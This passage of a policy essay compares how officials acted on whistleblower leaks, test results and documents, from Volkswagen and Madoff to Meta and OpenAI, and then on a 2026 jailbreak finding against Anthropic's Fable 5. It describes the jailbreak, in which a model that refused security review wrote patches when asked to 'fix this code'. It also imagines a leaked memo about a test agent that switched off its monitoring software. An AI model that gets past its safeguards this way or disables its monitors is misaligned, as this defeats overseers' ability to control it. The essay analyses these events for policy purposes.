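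In Paul Milgrom's model of disclosure, a regulator assumes the worst about anything a firm leaves unexplained. The agencies' threat to withhold certificates from Volkswagen had much the same effect. They did not have to prove what the software did, because every month without an answer cost the company sales. American law requires no such certificate for an AI model, so a developer facing similar measurements could keep selling its model while disputing them.

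Europe had comparable evidence three years earlier but did much less with it. European law also banned defeat devices, but approval from one country's authority was valid across the Union, manufacturers could choose which authority to ask, and the Commission had no power to withdraw an approval. In practice, the emissions limits applied only to the laboratory test. Road tests became part of the approval process for new models in September 2017, six years after the Joint Research Centre's report and two years after the American case brought the problem to wide attention.

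### Eight years of warnings about Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme, in which earlier investors are paid with later investors' money. He claimed to earn steady returns by buying shares in large American companies and using options, contracts that can limit losses. Around 1999, Harry Markopolos, an options trader in Boston, tried and failed to reproduce the returns for his employer, which wanted a competing product. He sent an analysis to the Boston office of the SEC, the financial markets regulator, in May 2000 and sent more in 2001. In November 2005 he submitted a long memorandum, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", with about thirty reasons for suspicion.

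Markopolos had no internal documents, but others could check his case against Madoff without trusting his suspicions. Investors' statements showed only about seven losing months in fourteen and a half years, a record that no known strategy of the kind Madoff claimed to use could achieve. For a fund of that size, the strategy would also have needed more index options than existed on the Chicago exchange, a number anyone could look up. His submissions therefore count as a checkable disclosure rather than a vague one, because they gave a skeptical official specific things to ask for.

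In August 2009, the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, published a report of more than 450 pages on the agency's failure to uncover Madoff's fraud. He found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations. The Washington and New York offices ran two of the examinations over overlapping periods, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff told them.

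No one verified the trades with an independent party. Staff drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the reply would take too long to review. In May 2006 Madoff testified to the SEC and gave investigators the number of his account at the Depository Trust Company, the central body that holds American shares. He told Kotz after his conviction that he had expected them to call the depository and expose him within days, but they did not call. Kotz found that, for one day in January 2005, they would have learned that Madoff's account held less than $18 million in shares, while a single client's statements showed about $2.5 billion.

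Kotz mainly blamed incompetence and found no evidence of bribery or improper influence. Many of the staff were inexperienced and did not understand options. Some looked for a different offence, trading ahead of clients' orders, and stopped when they did not find it. Staff were also sceptical of Markopolos, who was neither an employee nor an investor and who they thought might want a reward, and they gave weight to Madoff's reputation. Markopolos's analysis was very strong evidence to anyone who understood the options market, but a reader who did not would judge it by the people involved, as listeners did with Jacob Coxon's resignation.

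The investigation that followed the 2005 memorandum resulted in Madoff registering as an investment adviser. The fraud ended in December 2008, when the financial crisis led clients to ask for about $7 billion back and he confessed to his sons. By then his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious.

Markopolos's failure counts against any simple claim that checkable evidence gets officials to act. Madoff was breaking a law, and the SEC had the power to shut him down and could have checked the allegation with one phone call. The SEC had the same advantages as the California board, but only the board's staff carried out the test.

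### One set of PFOA documents and two responses

DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical, to make Teflon at its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. Wilbur Tennant was a farmer whose cattle drank from a stream below a DuPont landfill. In the 1990s he saw them get sick and die. He filmed the animals and complained to state and federal officials. The EPA and DuPont each appointed three vets to investigate, and in their report the vets blamed the way Tennant looked after his herd.

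Tennant's lawyer, Robert Bilott, sued DuPont and obtained more than 110,000 pages of its records by court order. The records showed that DuPont had known for years that PFOA was in local drinking water, and had known since 1981 that it could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. In March 2001 Bilott sent the EPA and other authorities a letter that was 972 pages long with attachments.

American law requires a chemical company to tell the EPA promptly if it learns of a substantial risk to health or the environment. The documents showed what DuPont had known and when, and the agency could check its own files to confirm that the company had not reported it. The EPA brought a case in July 2004, and in December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend a further $6.25 million on environmental projects. The settlement was then the largest of its kind in the agency's history, though the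 total was less than six hours of the company's sales.

The second response, a limit on PFOA in drinking water, took until April 2024. No limit had existed for DuPont to break. To set one, the agency had to decide how much of the chemical does how much harm, and the documents could not establish that. Much of the best evidence came from the settlement of a class action that Bilott had also brought. The settlement paid for a health survey of about 69,000 people who lived near the plant and for a panel of three epidemiologists, who in 2011 and 2012 reported probable links with six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. So for a decade a company could point to real uncertainty about the danger. The agency issued non-binding guidance in 2009 and again in 2016, when it advised a maximum of 70 parts per trillion. The binding limit of 2024 is 4 parts per trillion. In May 2025 the agency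 said it would keep the limit but planned to give water suppliers two more years, until 2031, to meet it.

People other than regulators could also act on the documents. In 2006, eight companies, including DuPont, agreed to phase out PFOA by 2015 under a voluntary programme that the EPA had proposed. Private lawsuits cost DuPont and its former chemicals division $671 million in 2017. People around Parkersburg got filters, a health study and compensation through the courts long before there was a national rule.

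### What the fast cases had in common

The four cases contain six official responses to compare, because Volkswagen faced two sets of regulators and the EPA acted twice on PFOA.

| Response | Could officials check the evidence? | Was there a rule against it? | Was there a lever ready? | Was the record easy to read? | Time to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, United States | Yes, and they did | Yes | Yes, certificates for new models | Yes | 16 months |
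| Phone records | Yes, the government confirmed the order | Disputed until 2015 | Yes, a law about to expire | Yes | 24 months to a new law |
| PFOA, penalty | Yes, against the agency's own files | Yes | Yes | Yes, on what DuPont knew | 4 years 9 months |
| Volkswagen, Europe | Yes | Yes, but hard to enforce on the road | Weak | Less so | 6 years to road tests |
| Madoff | Yes, but they did not | Yes | Yes | No | None; he confessed after 8½ years |
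| PFOA, water limit | Only with years of research | No | No | No, on how much is harmful | 23 years |

Officials acted soonest when they could repeat or confirm the evidence themselves, when it showed a breach of an existing rule, when they had something to withhold, and when the record needed little interpretation. But six hand-picked rows cannot show how much each condition matters, especially as the conditions tend to occur together. The two PFOA responses are more informative than most of the table because they involved the same documents and the same agency, so the difference between five years and twenty-three must come from the question the agency was asking and the law it could use to answer it.

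The conditions also affect how high a response reaches on the response scale. The Volkswagen notice and the DuPont penalty both enforced existing rules against a named firm, which is level 4. A general binding rule, level 5, requires either legislation or a long administrative process. Congress passed one on phone records in two years, when an expiry date forced a vote and few people could show that the programme was useful. The EPA faced no comparable pressure to set a water limit.

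An authentic and alarming record can therefore still be the wrong kind of evidence for a particular decision. Officials might be able to use an AI company's log to prove within days that staff ignored an alarm, which would matter a great deal if a law required staff to respond to it. The same log would be little help in estimating how likely the next model is to cause a catastrophe. An official who wanted to set a general limit on training would face something like the EPA's problem with PFOA, except that the chemical's regulators could at least study people it had already harmed.

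Documents can also arrive too late to affect the first decision. Boeing employees' scathing messages about the 737 MAX reached Congress after two crashes had killed 346 people and regulators had grounded the aircraft. Bommasani and colleagues trace the tobacco companies' case from the research of the 1950s. Litigation exposed the companies' own findings but did not end in a settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general until 1998.

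### Leaks that changed nothing, and a warning that worked

The list of scandals in Wyden's 2011 speech has the same flaw as Beri and Baker's sample of successful whistleblowers, because it could not include programmes that stayed secret. He described secret programmes from the CIA's domestic spying to the wiretapping after September 2001, and their exposure was followed by investigations, indictments or new laws. The Snowden files and the Facebook papers are famous partly because officials reacted to them.

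Another disclosure in the same field failed even though it included documents. In early 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed a "secret room" at the company's building in San Francisco and gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation internal documents about the equipment that copied internet traffic there. A judge let a lawsuit against AT&T go ahead that summer, though he relied on what the government had already admitted about its wiretapping. In 2008 Congress gave phone companies immunity from such suits, and the court dismissed the case the following year. Measured only by its level, the response was strong, since a general law followed within about two and a half years of the disclosure, but that law protected the company whose documents Klein had disclosed.

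Some warnings have led to action without documentary evidence, and collecting only those that failed would be the opposite error. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. They had no accident or leaked file to report, and they wrote that their concern rested on judgements of potential risk. Scientists largely complied. A conference at Asilomar in California drew up safety principles in February 1975, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments in the laboratories it funded.

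The 1974 warning about recombinant DNA was expressed concern, and in under two years it produced a pause in research and a set of rules. The scientists who issued it were among those who would have done the experiments, so they could begin the pause themselves, and few of them stood to lose a fortune by waiting. The funder could already withdraw grants from laboratories that ignored the guidelines. By contrast, employees who warn about AI seldom control whether their company trains the next model, and their chief executives say that stopping alone would hand the lead to a competitor.

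## Leaked company documents about AI products and staff agreements

Three leaks from technology companies resemble the AI warnings more closely than the cases about diesel engines and drinking water do. Frances Haugen copied Facebook's research on its own users in 2021, the news site Vox published OpenAI's exit contracts in May 2024, and Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for chatbots in August 2025. Officials responded to all three, with actions ranging from a letter to a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion.

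### The Facebook papers

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook, which owns Instagram and renamed itself Meta in October 2021. According to Morris (2021), in *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare*, she left in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents and research. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them in mid-September. On one slide, Facebook's researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook accepted that the slide was genuine but replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and it published two of the slide decks with its own annotations to support this.

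Haugen's lawyers also filed complaints with the SEC, alleging that Facebook had misled investors about political division, teenagers' mental health and human trafficking (Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*). The complaints compared officials' public statements with the company's actual practice (Sherry, 2021, *Facebook whistleblower asserts company concealed the extent of harm it causes*). Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. The SEC is not known to have brought a case in response to the complaints.

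State officials did more, and many had taken a position before the leak, so their behaviour before and after it can be compared. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general, led by Tennessee's, had urged Facebook to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children under 13. Facebook kept working on it until 27 September, when it paused the project two weeks after the Journal's first stories. On 18 November, a coalition of states opened an investigation. In *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation Into Instagram's Impact on Young People* (2021), published by the Tennessee Attorney General's office, Attorney General Herbert Slatery said of the harm to young people, "Meta's own documents show that." People had long discussed this harm, but SiliconANGLE's *US states to investigate harm Instagram does to young people* (2021) notes that the company faced much more scrutiny once leaked documents suggested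 that it knew.

State consumer protection laws forbid companies to deceive the public, and a state can prove deception far more easily with a record of what a company knew when it was reassuring people. On 24 October 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta under these laws and a federal law on children's data. The Colorado Attorney General's *Bipartisan coalition of attorneys general file lawsuits against Meta* (2023) cites material that former employees had released, but adds that much of the federal complaint relied on confidential material. The states therefore probably had far more evidence by then than the documents Haugen had copied.

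### Two juries and a settlement

The documents reached juries in 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. A juror said they had chosen the maximum of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. The jurors saw a large amount of internal correspondence (Newsday, 2026), but the state had also gathered its own evidence, much as California's air regulators did when they repeated the Volkswagen measurements. State agents had opened accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and what Meta did about them. This makes it hard to estimate how much the leak contributed to the verdict. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

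The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, the ABA Journal reported. Her private lawsuit has no level on the response scale, but it helps explain why internal research was so useful. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but the judge let this case proceed because it concerned the design of the products. In WUSF's *A Facebook whistleblower sees real change coming for social media accountability* (2026), Haugen said jurors had heard that Meta tested safer designs, such as turning off notifications late at night, and chose not to use them. Haugen is not neutral, but records of design experiments are clearly good evidence in a case about design.

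The states' federal case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on 18 August, with four states going first. Jurors heard in opening arguments that one document described young users as "the best ones" and another called teenagers "hooked", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). Meta settled the following week, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

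Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). That averages $1.2 billion a year, or a little over two days of Meta's 2025 revenue. The changes to its products may matter more. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on use between midnight and 6am, and an independent auditor who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

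The settlement is enforcement against a named firm (level 4), but its terms also put pressure on other companies. About $5 billion of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and together making a matching payment (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The states were trying to use a case against one company to get something close to the general rule that Congress had not passed.

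Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, five months after the leak. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 to 117, without the duty of care that senators call essential, which would require reasonable steps to prevent harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee unanimously approved its own bill on 5 August, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Despite the well-known documents and near-unanimous Senate votes, Congress had not enacted a general federal law by the time Meta settled, five years after the leak.

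The leak contributed a good deal to the states' success. *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases* (Hughes, 2026) credits both whistleblowers who took documents and other former employees. But the attorneys general were worried about Instagram before they saw any of the documents, and they might eventually have investigated without them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike posted his complaint about OpenAI's priorities, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. It forbade them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later signed *A Right to Warn*,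 had refused to sign the agreement, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

Sam Altman responded the next day. He confirmed that the provision existed but said that the company had never used it and that he had not known about it, Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. On 22 May Vox published some of the papers. According to Business Insider, they included incorporation documents from April 2023 for the company that handles OpenAI's equity, which bore Altman's signature and gave that company broad powers over the equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took this as a sign that Altman did know about the provision. His signature made his denial much harder to accept without further explanation, though it does not prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign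 many things they have not read closely.

Within about a week of the first report, and before any official had acted, OpenAI said that it was releasing former employees from the ban on criticism and would not cancel anyone's vested equity. In July, The Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's staff agreements. The SEC had authority over the subject because it forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it, but no enforcement is known to have followed.

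Brian Schatz and four other senators sent their letter on 22 July, 66 days after the first Vox report. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024), they wanted OpenAI to commit to not enforcing the agreements and to remove any other terms that could punish staff for raising concerns. They also asked about cybersecurity and about a Post report that the company had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a release date. They set a deadline of 13 August. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, said that the requests were "not sufficient" to undo the message the agreements had sent.

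This is close to a matched comparison between a statement and a record. Leike's thread and the first report about the contracts came out on the same day, concerned the same company, and led to questions in the same letter. Officials therefore responded to both at level 2 and equally quickly.

OpenAI itself responded differently, dropping the contract terms within days. On Leike's complaint that safety researchers lacked computing power, Altman restated the company's promise in August but announced no new commitment. The main reason for the difference may be what OpenAI had to give up, rather than the evidence. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity, so it lost little by giving up the power to do so, whereas it could not use chips given to safety research to train or sell a product. A leaked table of computing budgets would have been a fairer test of the value of documentary evidence,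 because it would have supported the same demand as Leike's thread.

The contracts were nearly conclusive evidence that OpenAI had threatened its former staff, but they did not prove that its models posed a catastrophic risk. A company with safe models might use the same contracts to protect its reputation, so the likelihood ratio for the models being dangerous was probably only a little above 1.

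They did affect how much officials could learn from other people. While the agreements were in force, a former employee might have stayed silent because they had no concerns or because they wanted to keep their shares. Once OpenAI had released former employees from the agreements, silence became a somewhat better sign that they had nothing to report. *A Right to Warn* came out on 4 June, eighteen days after the first Vox report. Its signatories might have published it even without the release. Some of them stayed anonymous, so the release had not removed every fear.

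The agreements may still contribute to a binding rule. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Chuck Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed protections for AI whistleblowers as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Its wording was nearly the same as that of Grassley's 2025 bill.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to the story as carried by Dawn, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, had also broken the Facebook story at the Journal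 four years earlier. Reuters asked Meta about the document before publishing, and Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages about romance with children.

Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day. In Hawley (2025), *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, he noted that Meta had acknowledged the reports and had made retractions only after the content came to light, and he told the company to preserve its records and produce them for Congress. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to about a dozen AI companies, citing Meta's rules and warning that they would hold companies responsible for knowingly harming children. Their letter belongs at level 1 because it was a public warning rather than a set of questions, although the attorneys general had the power to sue.

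On 11 September the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and how they limited the harm to children. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, but companies have to answer, which makes this level 3. In October Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

| Leak | Official act | Time after first report | Level |
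|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook papers | Several states open an investigation | 9 weeks | 2, later 3 |
| Facebook papers | 42 attorneys general sue | 25 months | 4 |
| Facebook papers | Meta settles with 47 states | Just under 5 years | 4 |
| OpenAI exit agreements | Five senators write to Altman | 9 weeks | 2 |
| Meta chatbot rules | Hawley opens an inquiry | 1 day | 2 |
| Meta chatbot rules | 44 attorneys general issue a warning | 11 days | 1 |
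| Meta chatbot rules | FTC orders seven companies to answer | 4 weeks | 3 |

The leak was not the only cause of these actions. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, cited the Reuters report in a letter to Zuckerberg, but he had already written to him about AI chatbots in September 2023. In late August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and other families had been suing the chatbot company Character.AI since 2024. The FTC sent its orders to both companies as well as to Meta, so the lawsuits may have influenced the agency at least as much as the leak did.

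California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, a general binding rule (level 5) at the state level. But legislators had introduced the bill in January, seven months before the Reuters report. A U.S. Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals in August 2026, covering both chatbots and addictive design, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. As with the Facebook papers, the documents quickly led to investigations, but Congress moved much more slowly.

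### Why officials acted on the chatbot rules within a day

Meta confirmed that the document was real, so officials did not have to establish that themselves. Hawley could begin by asking who had approved the rules. Judge Kennelly had no such admission to work from in the AT&T case. Meta had a reason to confirm quickly, since it could delete the worst passages at once and describe them as a mistake.

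Readers without technical expertise could also understand what was wrong. The document gave examples of acceptable replies, and a senator could judge a chatbot's romantic reply to a child without an adviser's help. By contrast, the SEC staff who read Harry Markopolos's memorandum about Bernard Madoff needed to understand options trading, and many did not.

The potential victims were children, whom voters of both parties want to protect, and parents who had lost children were willing to speak publicly. The document named no child and did not prove that any chatbot had harmed one. But officials could easily picture who might suffer without having to estimate a probability.

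Finally, officials could respond under existing law. The states could use the consumer protection laws they were already using against Meta, and the FTC could use its power to demand information.

The OpenAI contracts shared nearly all of these advantages. Altman had admitted that the provision existed, a lay reader could follow it, the victims were known and an SEC rule covered at least part of the conduct. Yet the senators took nine weeks to send a letter. One likely reason is that the victims were highly paid engineers who might lose shares, whereas the chatbot rules affected children. Another is that OpenAI had already promised to fix the problem, so officials had less to demand, although Hawley acted despite Meta's quick deletion.

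### What a leaked memo about loss of control would lack

Suppose someone leaks a memo from a frontier developer's safety staff. The staff write that a test agent switched off the software monitoring it, that nobody knows how, and that they want to delay the next run by six weeks. A manager has written "proceed" at the bottom.

The developer might not confirm the memo. It could say that it doesn't discuss security weaknesses, which is a legitimate reason for silence but also a convenient one. Deleting a paragraph would not fix the problem, so confirming the memo would mean admitting to a danger that still existed. A committee could demand the original, but that might take months.

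Officials would understand "proceed" immediately but would find it harder to judge how serious the fault was. The company's experts might say that agents often do such things in tests and that the tests are meant to find these faults. If outside experts disagreed, a senator with no technical training would have to decide whom to trust. The document would then lose part of its value, because officials would again be weighing people's credibility.

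There might also be no victim if the agent never left the test, and if it did escape, the first victim might be another technology company. A later, more capable model could put everyone at risk, but those people would be harder to picture than a child using a chatbot. Penalties also depend on identifiable violations. The New Mexico jury multiplied $5,000 by its estimate of the number of young people affected, and there is nothing similar to count when staff contain a fault during a test.

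Whether existing law applied would depend partly on what the company had told the public. Sayidali and colleagues point out that many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal, so continuing the run might break no rule. But if the developer had publicly claimed that it could monitor all its test agents, the memo would be evidence that it knew otherwise, much like the research that Meta kept to itself. California's frontier AI law also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An official would therefore want to compare the memo with the company's press releases. The memo alone might lead to an inquiry or a subpoena, but a contradiction between the two could justify a lawsuit.

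The person who leaked the memo might have little legal protection. Sayidali and colleagues note that California's law covers safety disclosures only when they concern a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. An engineer who sees an unexplained failure in a test may not be able to show that it meets this threshold. Grassley's bill would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, which fits a memo about a particular fault better than a general warning about the industry.

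The memo might also never be written. Meta began restricting its research teams after Haugen's disclosures, according to a press article that Currier quotes, while newer companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have invested heavily in researchers who study the effects of their models. If leaked safety research harms AI developers as much as it harmed Meta, they will have a reason to commission less of it, or to ask staff to raise problems by phone. One safeguard is the auditor in Meta's settlement, who will have broad access to the company's information and report regularly, so the states will not have to wait for an employee to write down a concern and for someone else to leak it.

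## Evaluation results as grounds for government action

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline that night. About a day earlier, a chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary about a test result. No resignation or leaked memo about AI has had so large an effect so quickly. But the government has never published its grounds, and the test result was weaker evidence than the government's response suggests.

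### From a score to a harm

In an evaluation report, testers normally record which version of a model they used, whether its safeguards were on, what tasks and tools they gave it, and how they scored the results. Companies publish these results in a "system card" when they release a new model. According to their system card, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two forms of one underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in risky fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a few trusted partners could use it. A hacking score for one may therefore be a poor guide to the other.

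An official has to infer a real-world ability from the score, and then a harm from that ability. Kahn (2026) notes in *'Fix this code'* that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking. To conclude that Mythos could break into a bank, the official must assume that the bank's network resembles the simulated ones and that the bank's staff would not stop the attack.

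To conclude that a release would cause harm, she must also assume that attackers would get past the safeguards, that the model would help them more than the tools they already have, and that the bank would be slower than the attackers to use AI to find its own weak points. The hacking score provides almost no evidence about these assumptions.

### How Amazon's test led to export controls

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. In April, it had given the first Mythos model only to a limited group defending important software. Anthropic wrote in its launch post for Fable 5 that models of this class "present significant risks". Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5's safeguards and found a way to get past them (a jailbreak), which Amazon reported to Anthropic.

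*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the next steps from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, which he did that day. Amazon also shared its report with the administration, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in Anthropic's product.

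Accounts of Friday differ. Officials told reporters they spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not give details of the threat. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, arrived at 5.21pm. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account, Anthropic would need a licence before it gave any foreign national access, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all of them.

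This was enforcement against a named firm, which is level 4 on the response scale. It restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

### What the test found

Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. By her account, as described by Kahn, the researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but when asked to "fix this code", it wrote patches. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the patches. Since the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

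The report was therefore good evidence that a user could get round a safeguard, but much weaker evidence that the user would gain anything dangerous. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested with the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If models without special hacking ability can do the same thing, the result is about as probable whether or not Fable 5 is unusually dangerous (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

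Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris is a neutral judge, because Anthropic wanted its models back and had given Moussouris the document she was working from. But about 100 security professionals signed an open letter making the same point about other models, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* describes the capabilities in the report as, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

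A better argument for the order is that if three plain words can defeat one safeguard, others may fail too. According to CyberScoop, the report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving users access to Mythos's more dangerous abilities were coming soon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that someone would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. An official who believed Anthropic about the danger behind the safeguards might reasonably act on a small probability that they would fail. But she would be relying mostly on a forecast and Anthropic's own warnings, and only modestly on Amazon's result.

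Officials also had reasons to act that did not depend on the result. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list of those approved to access Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over military use of its models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied that this dispute was connected to the order, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

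Sacks said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused the administration's request, and that it then reluctantly imposed the controls. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the controls on the company's response to the concerns. Another source told Axios that the order would never have been issued if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. By these accounts, officials were punishing a refusal as well as reacting to a test. They were also wary of Moussouris, who was explaining the test. Kahn notes that, according to one unnamed source, the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

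### What the government has disclosed

The government has not disclosed its grounds for the order. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter four days later, so outsiders could check his legal reasoning but not his facts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but did not explain how the models would be used for it.

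| Evidence | Who supplied it | What the public has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the jailbreak | Amazon | Descriptions by Moussouris and Anthropic |
| Calls to senior officials | At least five other companies | Only that the calls took place |
| Assessment of the models' risks | The government, by its own account | Nothing |

The last row comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls. S&P Global (2026) reported that at a House hearing in July, he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

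CAISI's opinion is known only through Anthropic, which wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the original safeguards seem unlikely to have been the main problem. CAISI could still have thought the underlying model too dangerous even with strong safeguards, but nobody outside the government can tell.

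Kessler also explained how the department could act without more documentation. It had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Unlike a licence application, such a letter does not have to be reviewed by other departments. The California and federal regulators who confronted Volkswagen repeated the road measurements themselves before using their power over the company. The Commerce Department has not shown that it did anything comparable. A researcher at LawAI, a legal think tank, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

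On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask for the missing evidence: the technical evaluations behind the order and the results of any comparison with other models on the market (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five Democratic senators were still asking about standards after the models had returned, in a letter that the Office of Sen. Mark Warner announced in August. In the text from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), dated 3 August, they described the grounds as "an undisclosed national security concern later described as a narrow jailbreak finding".

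The senators accepted that the danger might have been real, but complained that nobody could predict what would trigger the next order and that customers might switch to Chinese models as a result. Among their nine requests, they asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, whether outside experts could take part, and how a company could rebut the evidence against it. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days. The administration is not known to have answered either letter publicly.

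The government relaxed the order on 26 June by allowing selected organisations to use Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not need to name a threshold that the models had crossed and then met. He lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to conditions that, according to DW, included looking proactively for security risks and cooperating with the government. Both models were available again on 1 July.

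In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic could at least tell from Amazon's report exactly what to repair, which it could not have learned from a resignation or a probability estimate.

### GPT-5.6 and a framework the public cannot read

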